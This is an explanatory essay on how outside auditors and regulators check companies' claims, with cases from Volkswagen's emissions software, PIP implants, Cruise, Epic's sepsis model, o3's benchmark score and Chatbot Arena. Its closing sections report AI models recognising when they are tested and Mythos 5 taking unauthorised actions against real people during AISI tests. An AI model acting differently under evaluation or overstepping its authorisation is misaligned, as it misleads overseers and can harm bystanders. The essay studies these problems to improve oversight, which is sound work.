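Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead. In November 2024, ten months after the report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). This doesn't prove that the lawyers were wrong about the motive, because a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. But the lawyers worked for Cruise and General Motors, and they did not interview any of the regulators.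 The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about General Motors' own.

Prosecutors still gave Cruise credit for the investigation, partly because the company shared information that they could not otherwise have obtained. A commissioned inquiry can therefore help collect facts, but someone other than the company's lawyers should interpret them. Investors in General Motors are separately suing for fraud over claims about how capable and ready for business the robotaxis were. Cruise argues that they have no standing to sue, according to Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*.

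### Volkswagen's cars recognise the test

As EHS Today's *EPA* explains, carmakers certify that their vehicles will meet US exhaust emission limits, but they can't sell a car without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). NHTSA has no such power over brakes. The EPA also does some confirmatory testing. Volkswagen nevertheless sold diesel cars that broke the limits in every model year from 2009 to 2015.

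In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a set pattern of speeds, and nobody needs to steer it. Volkswagen's software detected these tests by checking the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. According to the EPA's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". When they matched the test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reported that roughly 482,000 cars in the United States were affected.

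Watching Volkswagen run the test, or repeating it independently, would not have exposed the fraud, because the cars met the limit in the laboratory and would have passed however often the test was repeated. The rule of three is misleading here because it assumes that a system behaves the same way in the test as in use. AI models that can detect when they are being tested create a similar problem.

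The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesels: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Ordinary driving doesn't follow the laboratory test pattern, so the Volkswagens' software reduced the emissions controls on the road. The discrepancy between the laboratory and road results puzzled the researchers. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* dates their analysis to 2014.

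The EPA and its Californian counterpart, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), then investigated. In September 2015, after they demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the software (CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The regulators had leverage that the university researchers lacked, because Volkswagen needed certificates for its future cars. Getting the admission took both the researchers' exhaust measurements and the regulators' power to demand an explanation.

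The EPA soon told carmakers it would add further checks for such software to its own testing, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). Less predictable testing also makes it harder for an honest company to know whether its product will pass. The repeatable driving tests that NHTSA wants would avoid that problem. But if every test used the same arrangement of cones, a robotaxi company could tune its software to that arrangement, perhaps without intending to cheat. NHTSA could publish the pass mark and the range of possible road closures, then choose the closures on the day of the test.

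### PIP's auditor checks the procedures

The German company TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, certified its implants. PIP filled them with industrial-grade silicone, which was much cheaper than the medical-grade gel it claimed to use. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants by the time they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). Investigators discovered the substitution that year, and TÜV then suspended the certificates.

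TÜV Rheinland argued that its job was to check PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. It added in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* that PIP had systematically hidden any evidence of the other material. French courts convicted PIP and its managers of defrauding TÜV. An auditor can truthfully report that a factory has a sound written procedure for buying gel even while its workers use something else. If the auditor announces its visits, the factory also has time to move incriminating drums and papers. But a patient told that an auditor had certified her implant would probably assume that somebody had checked what was inside it.

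Comparing PIP's implant sales with its purchases of approved gel might have exposed the fraud without a surprise visit, by showing that PIP was selling far more implants than that gel could fill. TÜV's side had stated that it checked PIP's raw-material records, so France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, ruled that it should have investigated further, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). For example, 10,000 implants with 300 grams of gel each require three tonnes. If the maker has bought only one tonne, the auditor should ask what the other implants contain.

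PIP could have falsified its purchase records, but the gel supplier would still have had its own sales records. The court already knew about the fraud when it suggested comparing PIP's purchases with its sales, which made the check look more obvious. Even so, this is a basic way to test a company's accounts, and a competent auditor could have thought of it at the time.

### Eight years of court rulings

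The courts took years to decide how much responsibility TÜV had. In 2013 a French court found it liable and ordered it to pay millions of euros. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* describes the first payments as provisional while experts worked out the full compensation. In July 2015 an appeal court cleared TÜV, so hundreds of women faced having to repay the money they had received, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

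In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if there is evidence that a device may not comply with the law. But the court left national courts to decide when a notified body that failed to do so had to pay victims, and Taylor Wessing (2017) questioned whether the ruling had increased the uncertainty. Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, described the ruling as more a clarification of the auditor's role than a decision on TÜV's liability.

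Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018) reported that in October 2018 the Court of Cassation threw out the ruling that had cleared TÜV Rheinland and sent the case to a different appeal court. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal cleared the company of liability towards "many plaintiffs", according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).

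This uncertainty matters because fear of liability is supposed to make paid auditors careful. An auditor deciding in 2005 how closely to examine PIP's records could hardly have estimated what missing the fraud would cost it, since courts still disagreed about the auditor's liability more than a decade later. A law that listed the minimum checks, such as comparing purchases with sales, would have made the auditor's duty clearer and negligence easier to prove.

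The EU now requires some unannounced visits, but a surprise visit to an AI developer would reveal little if the auditor only read the developer's written safety procedures. The auditor would also need to confirm that the model on sale is the one the developer tested.

### Evidence the company could not control

| Case | Who tested | Who judged | Who could refuse | How the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
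| Cruise | Cruise | The DMV judged the driving, and the utilities commission the passenger safety plan | Both agencies | Another agency told the DMV about the second movement |
| Volkswagen | Volkswagen, with some tests by the EPA | EPA | EPA | University researchers measured exhaust on the road |
| PIP | PIP | TÜV Rheinland | TÜV Rheinland | Investigators found industrial silicone |

All three companies needed approval from an outside body, but they controlled much of the evidence that body saw. Cruise's employees chose what to point out about the crash. Volkswagen's software could change the result even when the EPA ran the test, and PIP could hide materials before its auditor arrived. An independent reviewer therefore needs at least some evidence that the company can't select or alter. California could require robotaxis to send complete recordings of serious crashes directly to the DMV,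 so the department wouldn't depend on a company's presentation or its internet connection.

The involvement of several agencies also helped in the Cruise case. The DMV discovered the omission within weeks because another agency knew what had happened, though California's two separate approvals can cause delay. Volkswagen's fraud lasted for years, but researchers could measure the cars on the road without the company's permission or internal records. Outsiders had much less information about medical devices in Europe. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) describes a study in which researchers asked the makers of devices recalled in Britain for their safety data, and only 2% provided any.

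These cases can't show whether regulators fail less often than private auditors, since they are well known because the checks failed. A famous scandal could come from a system where fraud lies behind one certificate in ten or from one where it lies behind one in 10,000. The cases also leave out undiscovered frauds. Until 2014, anyone counting successful emissions checks would have included Volkswagen's. The cases probably also exaggerate the role of deception, since a company that honestly overlooks a hazard attracts less attention than one that hides it.

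Measuring the failure rate requires choosing claims to check before anyone knows which are false. The repeat checks in Gujarat did this for pollution readings. The DMV could do it for robotaxis by demanding the raw test records behind a random sample of applications.

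## Outside checks of claims that companies made for themselves

People at Volkswagen and PIP knew that their companies' claims were false. But a claim can mislead without anyone lying. A selective claim is true but leaves out results that would change a reader's mind. An honest claim can also be accurate where the company tested its product but wrong in a new setting. An auditor who is good at spotting forged records may miss both problems.

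Outsiders have tested companies' claims about hospital software, AI models, hiring tools and websites. They mostly chose claims that were prominent or already looked doubtful, so we can't use their results to estimate how often companies' claims are wrong. The results are more useful for working out which errors an audit could catch.

### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Scoring patients at random would give an AUC of about 0.5.

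Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the claim in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it flagged a patient whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics in only 7% of the sepsis cases.

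*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version, so Epic's figure was about right for some hospitals and badly wrong for others. This looks more like an honest claim that failed in new settings than a false one.

The model's design was also flawed because it used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model with this input can score well by flagging those same patients. Epic had also evaluated the model against nonclinical labels for sepsis, which may have made its results look better than those of outside researchers.

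Epic released a second version in 2022 that fixed these problems and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Epic had told the researchers in an online meeting that its own tests at three sites gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86.

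| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time Epic's claim roughly held, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But a single AUC doesn't show how many cases a hospital would miss or how many false alerts its staff would face at a given alert threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and possibly far fewer. At every site, most of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

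The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises that the model can't score them reliably. This excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If an alarm catches 60% of the remaining patients but misses everyone in the excluded group, it catches about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis patients. A hospital that saw only the headline result could easily overestimate how many patients the alarm would catch.

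Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital check the model on its own patients. All four health systems had tuned the model before using it, so the results may not apply to hospitals that haven't. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### OpenAI's o3 and a 25% score

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions created by the research institute Epoch AI. According to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025), Epoch published its own result on 18 April 2025, which showed that the publicly released version of o3 solved about 10%. Later models soon did much better, but the gap shows how a claim about one version can mislead people about another.

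The difference in scores had several innocent explanations. OpenAI's research director, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% result used "aggressive" computing settings, which let the model spend much longer on each problem. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI's original results had also included a lower score (Dataconomy, 2025). BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* adds that the public o3 was a different model. The ARC Prize Foundation said that every released version used less computing power than the earlier version it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the public model for speed and ordinary use.

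The questions may also have differed, since Epoch's test had 290 problems and OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. That probably can't explain the entire gap. A model that solved 25% of 180 problems got 45 right. If the later set contained all of those problems, the same model would score at least 45 out of 290, or about 16%, even if it failed every new question. The different model and computing settings are the obvious candidates for explaining the rest.

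The December claim may well have been true of the system OpenAI tested, but it was a poor guide to the product people could buy in April. Buyers needed the released model's score at the settings it would run on, or at least a clear warning that the tested and released systems were different.

Epoch wasn't completely independent of OpenAI, which had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that the institute had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the questions hadn't known the details, and that it should have been more open with them. The funding gave Epoch a reason to favor OpenAI, so bias is unlikely to explain why Epoch's score was lower. But if Epoch had confirmed the 25%, readers would have had more reason to doubt its result.

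### Choosing the best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of language models. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into scores, and developers advertise high rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

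The researchers tested the effect by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap came entirely from luck in the voting. A lead of that size means voters prefer the higher-ranked model only about 52% of the time, but it was enough to gain several places. In a second test, two slightly different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

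The more versions a company submits, the more luck can raise its best score. The scores of the two identical copies had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. If a company submitted 27 identical copies with that margin of error and published the best score, luck alone would add about 21 points on average. Real versions differ, so the gain would also include some genuine improvement.

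It is reasonable for a company to build 27 versions and release the best. The problem is publishing the score it used to make that choice, because that score probably reflects luck as well as quality. The company could avoid this by choosing a version on one set of votes and publishing its score on a fresh set.

Singh and colleagues instead want the site to publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Bolton and colleagues recommended much the same for credit ratings. Publishing every score would help readers most if the site showed the number of attempts beside each one.

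The researchers disclosed that some of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and that they began the study after a model they had submitted seemed to appear in too few contests. That's a good reason to be careful with their criticism of rivals' motives, but it doesn't affect the result from the two identical copies, which another company could repeat.

They also found that training on data from the site can raise a model's score. When Arena data made up 70% of the material in one stage of training, a model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. A developer can therefore report a genuine score and hide nothing, yet still give a misleading impression of how well the model will do on other tasks.

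### What developers don't document

A company can also avoid making a false claim by saying very little. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Most of the popular models had a card, but the amount of useful information varied widely. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and were much more likely to leave out the limitations and evaluation sections, which a buyer would need to judge a new use.

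The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads of these models tended to rise afterwards. The link was only moderate, but if it is real, developers have some commercial reason to write better cards, though less reason to describe a serious weakness in them.

Larger companies publish much longer documents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle.

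The fall is hard to interpret because the test changed. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same, and the researchers made some of the old ones stricter. They also added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Some companies did become less open, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but it stopped in 2025.

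No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. This is the most important result for verification, and it doesn't depend on comparing years. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may be reproducing answers from that data, so a high score is weak evidence that it can handle new problems. Few companies published the code and exact prompts that the index counted as enough for outsiders to repeat their tests.

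The index scores companies on whether they disclose information, but does not test whether the disclosures are true or the products are safe. A company that is open about a dangerous model could therefore score higher than one that discloses little about a safe model. Auditors can still use the index to decide where to ask questions first.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City has tried to make outside checks compulsory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40,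 or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Wright and colleagues checked compliance in 2024 by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or have a large influence on it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

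The city's enforcement agency did little to check whether companies were complying with the AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and re-examined 32 companies that the agency had reviewed. The agency had found one possible violation, and the Comptroller's auditors found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the agency handled complaints. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they are unlikely to complain. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

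Those 17 cases are only possible violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole city. Still, the comparison is useful because both sets of officials examined the same companies. It suggests that the agency didn't check carefully enough, and that a regulator won't necessarily do better than an outside auditor.

The law's biggest weakness is that an employer can avoid it without making any claim. New York could require large employers to sign a statement each year saying whether they use automated hiring tools and, if so, why they think the law does or doesn't cover them. Inspectors would then have claims to check, and employers that lied could face a penalty.

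### Privacy seals and confessions

A voluntary certificate can also attract untrustworthy companies. In the 2000s, websites could pay TRUSTe for a seal certifying that they followed its privacy rules. Using automated tests for problems such as unwanted software and spam, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that about 5.4% of certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. Dubious sites had more to gain from the seal than honest, well-known shops did, and Edelman blamed TRUSTe's lax checks for letting too many of the dubious sites through.

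TRUSTe's seal covered a site's privacy practices, so a site that sent spam might still have met the seal's rules. But visitors probably assumed that a "trust" seal covered more, much as patients assumed that PIP's auditor had examined the gel. Edelman found no such problem with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was stricter about whom it certified. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

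A voluntary AI safety certificate that was easy to get could likewise attract the developers with the worst reputations, because they would have the strongest reason to buy one. A certifier could prevent that by refusing weak applicants and publishing the refusals, but it would lose fees by doing so.

Self-reporting looks better when companies report their own failures. The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find a violation, disclose it promptly and fix it. Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that did this later complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance. Regulators had started inspecting these companies less, and the improvement suggests that this was a sensible use of regulators' time.

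Companies chose whether to report their own violations, so the managers who did may already have decided to improve. Reporting would then be a sign of good management rather than its cause. A regulator could still use these reports to decide which companies to inspect, as long as the reward for reporting isn't so generous that badly run companies start reporting trivial violations to get it.

In an earlier study, Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators were inspecting them and their competitors heavily. Companies with a poor record were less likely to keep such promises. This is some of the best evidence for self-attestation, but it supports using self-attestation alongside inspections rather than replacing them.

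A website paid a modest fee for a privacy seal that said something flattering about it. A company that reports its own violation gives the regulator information that could hurt the company, so its report is much easier to believe than a seal. Regulators could therefore give more weight to a developer's safety claims if the developer has promptly disclosed its own failures in the past, including ones that nobody else would have found.

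### Models that recognise a test

All of these checks assume that a product behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that made its cars behave differently when they were being tested. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, because tests often have features that real work lacks, such as an unusually neat problem or a computer network with nothing else on it.

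During cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran eight models through simulated tasks to see how common such behaviour was.

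Anthropic's newer models took unauthorised actions much less often than Mythos 5. They were also much better at recognising that the tasks were a test of their conduct, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the newer models were safer or only better at spotting tests.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, but recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 measure its behaviour in ordinary use. By the rule of three, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 100, rather than the 1 in 1,000 calculated from all 3,000 tests. Making the tests harder to recognise would help more than running another 3,000.

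A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may take risks that it would avoid if it thought real people could be hurt. That excuse is weak in the July case, because the model treated real people as part of the exercise. A failed test is still good evidence of a problem, even though a pass is less informative than it used to be. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

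Asking the model isn't a reliable alternative. In simulated repeats of the July incident, most of the models the researchers tested often took an action that the same models said, when asked separately, would harm real people. A developer or auditor who relied on those answers would have been too optimistic about how the models would behave.

If an AI system can recognise a test, an honest developer, a well-paid auditor and a government inspector may all run that test and get the same misleading result. The reforms that worked in Gujarat made pollution auditors report their readings truthfully, but they would not help here because the readings themselves would be wrong.

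More realistic tests may help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built simulated coding work that several models could tell apart from real use with accuracy close to guessing. That was in April, before the release of the models that recognised tests most often in October. UK AISI has also warned that models' growing recognition of tests is a reason to treat some of its sabotage results cautiously.

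Researchers can also look inside the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.2 and found that recognising a test had affected a meaningful choice in 43% of the test records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) credits the company for measuring this but complains that it didn't say how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because a model that became slightly more polite in 43% of tests would be much less worrying than one that hid dangerous behaviour in 5%.

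### What an audit before release could have caught

| Claim | What was wrong with it | Could an audit before release have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's diesels met the emissions limit | False | Yes, but only by testing the cars on the road |
| OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25% of FrontierMath | Selective at most, and about a different version | Yes, if the auditor had tested the version on sale at its normal settings |
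| A model's best score on Chatbot Arena | Selective | Yes, if the auditor had seen the scores of all the private versions |
| Epic's first sepsis model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Probably honest, but wrong at many new hospitals | Partly; an auditor could have questioned the use of antibiotic orders, but not predicted the result at each hospital |
| Newer AI models take fewer unauthorised actions | Possibly true, but the tests can't settle it | Not with tests that the models recognise |

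An audit is most useful against selective claims, because the missing results already exist and an auditor with access to the company's records can ask for them without running new tests. If the developer has to list every test it ran, the auditor could compare the list with the company's computing records, since a large unlisted test would still have used computing time.

False claims are harder to catch because the company may have falsified the records as well, so the auditor also needs evidence from outside the company's control.

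Even full access to a developer's files would not show that an honest claim fails in a new setting, because that evidence doesn't exist yet. Somebody has to try the product there, preferably before anyone depends on it. Hospitals can do this by running a model silently, so that it scores patients but doesn't alert anyone. The four health systems in the 2026 study ran Epic's old model this way after switching to the new one.

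A silent trial doesn't have to take long. MetroHealth had about five usable sepsis cases a day, so three weeks would have produced roughly 100. That is enough to measure the share of cases the model catches to within about ten percentage points, and would easily have shown if the model caught 33% instead of the 60% the hospital expected. A small hospital might need a year to collect as many cases, and could pool its results with similar hospitals instead.

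A robotaxi company can do something similar by letting its software plan each move on motorways at night while a human drives. If the software planned to enter a closed lane, the company would learn about the fault without endangering road workers. But the human's driving determines what the software encounters next, so a silent trial can't show how the car would recover from its own mistakes. The developer of an AI agent could record the actions it proposes in real work and have a person approve each one. Because the work would be real, the agent would also be less able to recognise it as a test.
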